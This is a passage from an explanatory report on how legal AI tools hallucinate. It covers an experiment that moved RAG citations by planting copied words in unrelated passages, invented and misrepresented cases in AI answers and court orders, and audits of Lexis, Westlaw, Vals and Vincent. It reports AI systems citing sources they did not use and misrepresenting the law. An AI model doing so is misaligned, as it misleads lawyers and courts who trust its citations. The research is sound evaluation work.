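A model may also settle on its answer before choosing a case to cite, then attach whichever passage looks like a match, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes whether a cited source supports a statement from whether the model's answer depended on that source. A source can support a statement even if the model didn't rely on it.

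Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a citation can move to the wrong source. Their method had three steps:

1. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four words from the answer and added them to a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence.
3. They asked the same question again and checked whether the citation had moved to the altered passage.

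In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its prompt.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, citations moved in this way for about 14%, 15% and 9% of the sentences tested on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and answer more accurately, but these did no better overall.

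The figures measure how often a model accepts a misleading passage when given one, not how often it cites the wrong source in normal use. But legal databases naturally contain many passages that could mislead a model. Thousands of opinions repeat the same stock phrases about notice, reasonableness or the burden of proof, and a model that matches on phrases could cite the wrong opinion. If the model's answer also came from memory, the lawyer would get an unsupported statement with a working link to a real case.

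### Drafting without a case search

Besides answering research questions, legal AI products now let a lawyer upload a contract, a complaint and some correspondence and ask for a draft motion. Depending on how the vendor built that feature, the software may retrieve passages only from the uploaded files and never search the case law database.

A motion needs authorities, and a model trained on many motions is likely to supply them. If its prompt contains no cases, the citations can come only from its training, as they did when ChatGPT invented cases for the lawyers in *Mata*. If the drafting tool shares a platform and brand with the research tool, the user may reasonably assume that the draft draws on the same database.

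The uploaded files can also contain false law. If an opponent's brief cites the invented *Harlow v. Tidewater Ferries*, a summary that repeats the citation would still count as grounded in the looser, computer-science sense. A vendor can reduce both risks by checking every citation in a draft against its database, but this has little to do with using the closed corpus as a source. The experiments above all gave their models retrieved passages to answer from, so they don't show how common these drafting errors are.

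### Invented cases inside the database

The database itself can also contain invented cases. Publishers add new court opinions quickly and in large numbers, and some of those opinions cite cases that do not exist.

The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. ChatGPT invented it for the lawyers in *Mata*, along with other cases, and its citation belongs to an unrelated case, *A.D. v. Azar*. The fake decision was an exhibit to the sanctions opinion, and the judge had added a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis still carried its text for a few days in 2023 before removing it. According to UNC Law Library, both databases also added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases.

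LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had not yet released their generative research tools, so the failure was in how opinions entered the databases, not in AI retrieval. It did little lasting harm. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to explain the danger in an opinion disciplining a lawyer.

Errors in a judge's reasoning are more troubling, because readers and software both treat a court's statements about the law as authoritative. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff used general-purpose AI tools. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted words that never appeared in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy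 (2025) noted that this broke the rules of both his chambers and the intern's law school.

The other ruling came from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the statute that its text does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft and that the court had then docketed the draft by mistake.

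The state pointed out errors two days after the date of the order, and the court replaced it with a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. In October 2026, more than a year later, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Mississippi, confirmed that the case was fictional. It vacated Wingate's later injunction and moved the lawsuit to another judge, but imposed no sanction.

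These rulings show that a genuine court order can cite a nonexistent case, but they are not evidence of how often closed-corpus tools invent law, since neither judge's staff had reportedly used one. If a database includes such an order, a search may return the passage with the fake citation, and a model could repeat it while accurately reproducing its source. Looking up the citation separately should still expose it. A false description of a real case would be harder to catch, since the case exists and a federal judge appears to vouch for the description.

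UNC Law Library counted 889 opinions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried the warnings about suspected fabrications as of June 5, 2026. The Westlaw notice describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and "not attributable to the Court". That description fits *Mata*, but it would be wrong for Wingate's order, where the court itself supplied the fake case. The newer Lexis notice refers more neutrally to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". LexisNexis also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind of error it was.

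These notices should work well for a lawyer who opens the opinion, but a retrieval system may miss them because it often searches passages rather than whole documents. An opinion that sanctions a lawyer might explain on its tenth page that the lawyer cited *Harlow* for the rule that ferry operators must give written notice. That sentence closely matches the ferry question, but the warning is nine pages away. A vendor could attach the warning to every passage or keep suspect passages out of AI searches. UNC Law Library's account covers what readers see on the page, not whether either company has taken either step.

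## The Stanford audit of Lexis and Westlaw tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues produced the first independent figures on how often commercial closed-corpus tools go wrong. They put 202 legal questions to one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters, and judged 17% of the answers from Lexis+ AI and 33% of those from Westlaw AI-Assisted Research to be hallucinations. Both rates cover much more than invented cases. The figures below come from the version of the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* (2025), which followed two preprints in May 2024.

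### Questions and grading

The researchers preregistered the study, filing their questions with a public registry before running them, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools answered badly. The one exception was a question on abortion law, which they had already tried. After registering, they slightly reworded 15 questions, mostly to specify federal rather than state courts. Leaving out those 15 lowers the hallucination rate from 33% to 31% for Westlaw and from 17% to 16% for Lexis+ AI.

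| Category | Questions | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam problems, well-known rules and doctrines, how one Supreme Court decision treated another | "What are the four fair use factors?" |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Issues that divide the federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, local court rules | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
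| False premise | 22 | Mistaken or absurd claims about the law | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or citation of a case | Who wrote the majority opinion in a 1994 patent case? |

Twenty of the general questions came from a bar exam preparation course and 20 from LegalBench, a set of legal tests for AI. The researchers wrote or adapted the rest. Because the vendors restrict automated access, they pasted each question by hand into a new conversation, which limited how many they could ask. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from May 23 to 27. GPT-4, the comparison, had no database to search. The researchers instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess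 more.

The researchers labeled each answer accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement, including on a side issue, or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals, answers without citations and answers that missed the point of the question counted as incomplete.

One of three graders scored each answer by hand. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and could not see the earlier labels, then scored a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement for work of this kind, but a second grader would still have labeled about one answer in seven differently. When the researchers added Westlaw to the study, they rechecked every answer they had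 called a hallucination, and the results barely changed.

### Results

The percentages in this table come from the counts in the article's appendix.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Rough 95% interval for hallucinations | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 12–22% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 26–39% | 44% |
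| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 12–22% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 36–50% | 47% |

The intervals use the standard formula for a proportion, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the hallucination rate and *n* is 202. For Lexis+ AI, this gives 17% plus or minus about 5 percentage points. The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. It doesn't account for grading errors or for differences between that pool and the questions lawyers ask in practice.

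Lexis+ AI clearly did better than Westlaw on these questions, as their intervals are far from overlapping. All three legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which the researchers take as evidence that retrieval helps. But much of the advantage of the two Thomson Reuters products came from giving fewer complete answers, and the complete answers they did give were wrong about as often as GPT-4's. GPT-4, which had no database, also gave 98 accurate answers to Westlaw's 85. Of the three legal products, only Lexis+ AI had results that strongly support retrieval.

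*AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), cites an earlier study in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58–82% of legal queries. Because that study used different questions, GPT-4's 43% is the fairer comparison for the 17% rate, though a vendor could use the earlier range to claim an enormous improvement. The summary gives Westlaw's rate as "more than 34%", slightly higher than the journal's figure.

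### What the headline rate counts

The grading instructions included a "Fabricated" label for answers citing nonexistent sources, but the article does not report how often the graders used it. Any count would have been incomplete, because the graders assessed citations only in answers they had judged correct. If an answer misstated the law and cited an invented case, they marked it incorrect and did not score the citation. The audit therefore can't settle whether Westlaw produced almost no invented cases, as Thomson Reuters had suggested. The researchers have released half of their data, which others could check for invented cases.

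The published examples suggest that invented cases were uncommon. Magesh and colleagues describe 20 hallucinations in detail, ten from Westlaw, six from Lexis+ AI and four from Ask Practical Law AI, and none of them cites a nonexistent case. Even the three under the heading "Fabrications" involve real authorities. The examples are not a random sample, and the researchers may have picked them because they were instructive. However, they also mention a 2024 social media post reporting that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. Those might have been invented cases or real ones with the wrong date.

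A few of the hallucinations were minor. Ten questions asked for a citation in the standard legal format, and the graders marked it wrong if it omitted the court or was off by one year. Four of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations and one of the 34 from Lexis+ AI came from these questions. Most of the published examples are more serious:

- Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held about collateral for a fraudulent loan.
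- Westlaw reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not even mentioned the decision.
- Westlaw credited a court with recognizing that players of the online game Second Life own what they create. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.
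- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down.

All the cited decisions exist, so to catch these errors a lawyer would have to notice who was speaking or which side won.

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these documents with each answer and infer what had gone wrong. They could not see which passages reached the model, so the causes in this table are informed guesses. The percentages are shares of each product's hallucinations, and one hallucinated answer can have several causes.

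| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court or a later case had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of fact or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

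The most common cause of errors in Lexis+ AI was failing to find the right law. In Westlaw, it was misinterpreting the retrieved text, even when the search results looked relevant and helpful. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw mainly needed a model that interpreted the results more accurately.

### Two wrong answers, step by step

Two of the 202 questions were about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, so any account of his career was a hallucination. Westlaw and GPT-4 handled both correctly, Ask Practical Law AI gave no useful answer to either, and Lexis+ AI got both wrong.

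When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff, William Luther. They also point out that the word "judge" occurs nine times in the order, which is about 900 words long. These similarities apparently led the software to return the order even though no document in the database was by a Judge Wilgarten.

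The model then combined a real order with a false premise. It attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, then wrote that the plaintiff had appealed from "Judge Ellis's decision". The second statement drew on real events in the case, but it undermined the first by naming a different judge. Ellis had made an earlier ruling in the case but had not written this order either. A lawyer could have noticed the inconsistency without opening the case.

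The error in Westlaw's bankruptcy answer is harder to catch. Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure sets deadlines for creditors who want a court to declare that bankruptcy does not cancel a particular debt. According to Westlaw's answer, a paragraph of the rule states that these deadlines are "jurisdictional". If that were true, a court would have no power to hear a late complaint, even if the debtor never objected to the delay.

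The rule contains no such paragraph. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the deadlines in a closely related provision were not jurisdictional, so the claim is probably wrong as well as unsupported. The claim seems to have come from a real 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had retrieved, but *Kontrick* had probably made that decision bad law. The model attributed the old view to the rule itself, which gave that view much more authority than one trial-level court could. A creditor's lawyer who had just missed the deadline might have abandoned a complaint that the court could still hear.

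Although the researchers file this answer under "Fabrications", Rule 4007 exists, so it is a case of misrepresented authority and not a fabricated citation.

In other answers, Westlaw stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag, which marks a decision as no longer good law on at least one point. If so, this safeguard made errors harder to find, because it removed the citation whose flag would have warned the reader but left the proposition in the answer. In one example, Westlaw correctly described a rule about the powers of courts of equity, then added an exception with no citation. The exception matched the wording of a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. That decision appeared only in the search results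 below the answer.

### Refused access and a revised study

The first preprint, from May 23, 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told the legal technology blog LawSites that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers had instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and articles rather than the full body of case law.

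Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for primary-law research and would "understandably not perform well" at it. The objection was fair, since the product's small collection explains much of its 63% incomplete rate. It failed to answer any of the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. The researchers had also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's "nearly zero" claim without making clear that he was talking about the Westlaw product, which they had not tested. The difference could matter. When the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, it made up a reason. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw, which correctly answered that she had not dissented.

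LexisNexis disputed the study's hallucination rate but still used the mismatched comparison. In *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, the company advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at "more than three times the rate" of Ask Practical Law AI.

After the first preprint came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. They finished testing it by May 27 and released a revised preprint a few days later. Switching to the right product more than doubled Thomson Reuters' share of accurate answers, from about 19% to 42%, but also doubled its hallucination rate. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, whose author had criticized the first version for its choice of product, called the update "rigorous and insightful".

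The audit did not test Casetext's original CoCounsel, so it does not directly bear on the company's claim that the tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters first told Artificial Lawyer that AI-Assisted Research "leverages innovation in Casetext", but said a day later that the product contained none of CoCounsel's technology. By then Thomson Reuters had stopped selling case law research under the CoCounsel name, so outsiders could no longer test the original.

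### The vendors' other objections

LexisNexis complained that the researchers had never contacted it and had defined hallucination more broadly than usual. It also told LawSites that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22 and acknowledge in the journal that their results do not cover the newer version. The upgrade may well have helped, but LexisNexis did not publish the internal analysis behind its claim of a lower hallucination rate. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes another blog's complaint that both vendors had pointed "to internal data they have not made public".

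Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate, and suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that the company "very rarely or never" sees from customers. It did not say which types. Readers can test this objection using the article's appendix, by excluding the types the company most likely meant and recalculating the hallucination rates.

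| Questions included | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202 | 17% | 33% |
| Without false premises | 180 | 17% | 34% |
| Also without factual recall | 150 | 19% | 37% |
| Also without questions on how one case treated another, or with irrelevant text added | 120 | 17% | 40% |
| Well-known legal rules only | 20 | 0% | 45% |

Removing the odd questions makes Westlaw's results slightly worse. The false-premise questions were among the easier ones for the tools, which often corrected the mistake. On the 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the one about fair use, Westlaw hallucinated on nine, compared with one for GPT-4 and none for Lexis+ AI. That result is particularly hard to blame on difficult questions. Twenty questions are too few to give a precise rate, but lawyers surely ask questions like these.

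The remaining questions may still have been harder than a typical customer's. For example, thirty of them came from issues the Supreme Court had agreed to decide. Magesh and colleagues say they made the test challenging on purpose and that their rates are not an estimate for everyday use. They wanted to test vendors' claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and hard questions are a fair way to do that.

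The choice of questions also probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Thomson Reuters's 90% and the audit's 42%. On the 120 questions that remain after all the exclusions, Westlaw was accurate 49% of the time. Sampling error can't explain the gap either. In a post on benchmarking legal AI, Thomson Reuters (2025) calculates that a 10% error rate measured on 500 questions has a margin of error of only 2.6 percentage points. The company and the audit probably used different standards, since a response that gave the right answer but included an inaccuracy would fail the audit but might pass the company's test.

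The Thomson Reuters post also argues against treating all answers with errors as equally bad. It compares a long, careful answer whose only flaw is a wrong date in one citation with an answer that is wrong throughout. The audit would count both as hallucinations. Dahn had earlier sorted errors into three groups: a bad reference in a correct answer, a wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer, and an entirely wrong answer. He considered the risk of harm from the first two low and said the third was "quite rare" in the company's tests. This is a reasonable criticism of the headline rate, and it would have been useful for the researchers to report how many of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations fell into each group.

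But Dahn's reassurance depends on lawyers noticing the errors. In the 2025 post, which he co-wrote, the company says it has seen "plenty of examples" of wrong answers whose cited sources "simply corroborate the wrong answer". It tells users to go beyond the citations and consult a citator and other research tools. This is close to the researchers' view that a real citation can give false confidence. Dahn had also conceded in 2024 that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

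The company recommends having two graders assess each answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and not telling any of them which product produced it. It reports that its own lawyers disagree about 25% of the time on complex questions. The audit used only one grader for most answers, which is a weakness by the company's standard, although its measured disagreement rate was lower, at about 15%.

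### Did longer answers cause the difference?

The researchers offered answer length as a mitigating explanation for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to include a false one. LawSites emphasized this explanation in its report on the revised study.

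A rough calculation suggests that length explains a little under half of the gap. About 21% of the complete answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw. If every word carries the same small risk of error, then at Lexis+ AI's rate a 350-word answer would contain at least one error about 31% of the time, since 1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 0.31. Ask Practical Law AI is also evidence against length as a full explanation, because it wrote the shortest answers and had about the same error rate as Westlaw when it gave a complete one.

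A longer answer may raise an exception or related issue that a shorter one would miss, which Thomson Reuters says its customers value. But it also takes lawyers longer to check, and they have to check all of it if it has a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

### Old results quoted as current

These rates are out of date. LexisNexis has replaced Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal more than a year after the researchers tested its predecessor. The language models inside the products have also changed. Even during the study, the researchers noticed responses changing, particularly those from Lexis+ AI.

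Writing in LLRX in 2026, Charlotin called the audit "very nice" but "old and outdated", and said it was already behind the technology when it came out. He described people who still cite it against vendors as "foolish and cringe". He thought both specialist legal tools and general models had improved a lot since then, including at avoiding invented legal material. He was equally dismissive of the idea that retrieval, agents or any other technique has eliminated hallucinations.

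He is right about anyone who presents 17% or 33% as a current error rate. UNC Law Library came close to doing so in June 2026, when it wrote in the present tense that retrieval-based legal research systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". It cited the 2025 journal article, but that version appeared about a year after the tests, so a reader could easily miss that they took place in spring 2024.

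The audit is still reasonable evidence against the promises vendors made in 2023 and 2024, because it tested products from that period. The *Luther v. Locke* and Rule 4007 answers also still refute the argument that a tool restricted to genuine law can't get the law wrong, because that argument doesn't depend on which model the vendor uses. Charlotin gives no new error rates to show how much the products have improved since then.

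## Tests of legal AI products since the Stanford audit

Researchers still quote the Stanford audit's rates from spring 2024, partly because there seems to be no comparable audit of the products that replaced the ones it tested. The October 2026 paper *Commit or Abstain?* uses the 17–33% range as its evidence on commercial tools. Other tests have appeared since the audit, but they covered smaller vendors' products, single features of the large platforms, or a handful of questions. None of them reports how often a closed-corpus tool cites a case that does not exist.

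### The Vals legal research study

The broadest of these tests is *VLAIR* (2025), a legal research study by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products. It compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from a U.S. firm, who could use any research tool that did not involve generative AI.

Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions on U.S. law, with reference answers and the sources they expected to see. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. Vals put each question to each product at least three times in the first three weeks of July 2025, with no follow-up questions. It then removed details that would identify the product, and at least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response.

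Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score, "authoritativeness" (the quality of the cited sources) for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%. The four AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the legal products scored 78–81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT.

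ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the study mostly compared two kinds of retrieval, not retrieval with a model's memory. Searching legal databases seems to have produced better sources but not more accurate answers. The study may understate the legal products' advantage, because each question came with an instruction such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", which told ChatGPT where to look. ChatGPT scored higher for sources only in the category of questions that needed the most recent information.

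The AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, but Vals thinks the lawyers lost points for short answers that omitted parts of the model answer. On the FTC question, the lawyers cited the statute and one ruling without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80–100%. On a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products took it to be about real estate. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching.

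Vals also accidentally tested a false premise when one question named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products detected the mistake and answered under the right law, as did the lawyers. Vals discarded the question because it could not run a corrected version after the vendors had revoked its access to their systems. One question proves little, but the result is better than the false-premise experiments described earlier might suggest.

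### What an 80% score means

The accuracy score is an average of points, not the share of answers that were correct. Graders gave an answer three points if it was correct with at most minor omissions, two if it had minor errors, one if it had serious errors, and zero if it was wrong or missing. A product could score 80% (an average of 2.4 points out of three) with three-point answers to 80% of the questions and wrong answers to the rest, or with three-point answers to only 40% and minor errors in the other 60%.

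LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes the scores to mean that "roughly one in five responses contains errors". One in five is about the lowest error rate consistent with an 80% score, and the true rate could be considerably higher. The article also concludes that the best legal AI tools hallucinate 15–25% of the time. It doesn't show how it arrived at this range, which seems to combine the Vals scores with the 17% rate from Stanford. If so, the range mixes different measures from different years.

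The authoritativeness score can't be turned into a fabrication rate either. Graders looked for sources that exist, remain good law and support the answer. An answer that cited one of the expected cases and also the invented *Harlow v. Tidewater Ferries* would probably get one point out of three, but an answer that cited an expected case and left another statement without a citation could get one point too. Answers with no citations and answers whose citations are all useless both get zero. Vals could presumably count the invented cases in the responses, but its report doesn't include a count.

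The study also did not ask the products to find authorities for a particular argument or to produce formatted citations, the kinds of work in which invented cases have caused the most trouble. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked with Vals, told Artificial Lawyer that the study had not tested research for court filings, "which is really where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots.

### Which vendors stayed out

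The study has no results for Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis or vLex, whose products are most relevant to the claim about closed databases. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew Vincent AI before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. It does not name the vendor, which may have been vLex.

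Vals originally planned to include legal research in its first report, published in February 2025, and some vendors agreed to have their research tools tested. When Vals moved research into a separate study, those vendors opted out. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every task in the first report except legal research. Lexis+ AI therefore has no published results in either study.

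That first report covered Harvey, CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Oliver, a product from the startup Vecflow. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists seven tasks. Six involved work on documents, such as summarizing them, extracting data and marking up changes, and the seventh was research in EDGAR, the U.S. database of company filings. Harvey got the highest overall score, and CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four tasks that Thomson Reuters entered it in. The results are useful to a firm choosing a document tool, but they provide almost no evidence about invented cases because none of the tasks required a search for case law.

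The absent products did not necessarily do badly. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would read the Lexis+ AI withdrawal as damning, "rightly or wrongly". Artificial Lawyer suggests that a market leader has more to lose from a published comparison, even if it falls short by only 1%, and mentions complaints that products change too much between testing and publication. Still, a vendor that expects a poor score has the most reason to withdraw, so a study that allows withdrawals will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

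Vals also discloses that it has a customer relationship with at least one participant, without naming any. Scoring was blind and no vendor received the questions in advance, which gives some protection against favoritism, so the right to withdraw seems the bigger problem.

### The law student trial

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the work people produce with these tools. The working paper, released in March 2025, reported a randomized trial with 127 upper-level law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives the number in the published version as 137. The students completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might get, including a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement.

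For each assignment, the researchers randomly chose whether each student would use Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. The o1-preview model works through a problem in steps before answering, but unlike Vincent, it had no legal database to search.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes the working paper's hallucination counts:

| Condition | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 |
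| No AI | 4 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

If every student finished and the researchers divided the assignments evenly, there were about 254 assignments under each condition. That would be roughly one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent, one per 64 without AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. The difference between the three hallucinations with Vincent and the four without AI is too small to be meaningful. O1-preview's 11 is further from Vincent's three, but if the two tools were equally likely to cause a hallucination, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time.

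vLex's headline said that Vincent produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans. The working paper's abstract, as given by the Centre for the Governance of AI, more carefully says that students with Vincent produced "roughly the same amount" as students without AI. The published abstract likewise says only that Vincent did not add hallucinations.

These were not necessarily invented cases. Neither vLex's release nor LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) defines the term or separates fabricated citations from other errors. Students working without AI also produced four, which suggests that the category includes ordinary human mistakes. The trial's human baseline is a strength that the Stanford audit lacked.

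The trial also can't show how often Vincent fabricated material, because the researchers graded the work students handed in, and students could have deleted any invented cases they noticed. A low error count could therefore reflect careful students as much as a reliable tool. Clio, Vincent's owner, considers grading the finished work a strength because lawyers also review their drafts. That is a reasonable view for a firm deciding whether to buy the product.

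Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that retrieval reduces hallucinations. Their result is consistent with that, but Vincent and o1-preview differ in other ways. For example, Vincent supplies ready-made prompts, and the two products may have used different models. A cleaner test would run the same model with and without the database. The students did better legal analysis with o1-preview, which also improved overall quality more, by about 10–28% on four of the assignments, compared with 8–15% for Vincent.

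Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided no funding but gave the students free access. The researchers used the 2024 version of Vincent, so the results are nearly as old as Stanford's.

### Fifty-state surveys on Westlaw and Lexis

Stanford researchers, including Daniel Ho, who worked on the 2024 audit, have since tested newer features from both market leaders. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) covers Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey feature of Protégé in Lexis+ AI. Both tools compare the law of all 50 states, a job that can take lawyers weeks.

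Their benchmark has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. One set asks whether each state may deduct food stamp overpayments from a person's unemployment benefits. The reference answers come from a survey that U.S. Department of Labor attorneys compile over about six months. The researchers also tested STARA, a statute research system that some of them helped build at Stanford.

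In this table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that matched the Department's. Recall is the share of the Department's "yes" answers that the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Apparent false "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |

Both commercial results are poor. Judging from the paper's error counts, the Department's answer was "yes" for somewhat under half of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have scored perhaps 55–60%. (The paper itself gives an accuracy of 50% for always answering "yes", which doesn't quite fit those counts.)

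Westlaw answered "yes" far too often. On the food stamp question, it wrongly reported that 20 states had the power to make deductions, in some cases because it had misread laws on deducting child support. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. When the researchers asked 24 of the questions again, about three states at once instead of all 50, it changed 12 of its answers and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

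These figures should not be treated as precise. Westlaw limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that went with each question. The Department's survey also had many gaps. When the researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes, 135 were correct, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial products, so the 92% should not be compared with Westlaw's 58% or Lexis's 64%.

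A full correction probably wouldn't have improved Westlaw's results much, though. In a sample covering three types of question, only five of its 47 apparent false positives were correct, compared with three of eight for Lexis+ AI. STARA was also much slower than the commercial tools, taking about 50 minutes to survey all the states on one question even with several tasks running at once.

Most of the errors the paper describes are missed laws and misrepresented authority. "Misgrounded" citations were frequent in its sample of Westlaw results. The paper does not report a count of invented statutes, and it did not test case law. Its results are good evidence that newer tools from both companies still misread genuine law, at least in one difficult area, but they do not give an error rate for ordinary research on either platform.

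### Small tests by professors and librarians

One of the smallest tests produced the clearest example of a fabricated authority. Benjamin Perrin, a law professor in British Columbia, tried the Canadian version of Lexis+ AI between August and October 2024. In *Law professor gives Lexis+ AI a failing grade*, he reports that when he asked it to draft a motion to intervene before the Supreme Court of Canada, the draft referred to "Section 15.07 of the Canada Legislation", which does not exist.

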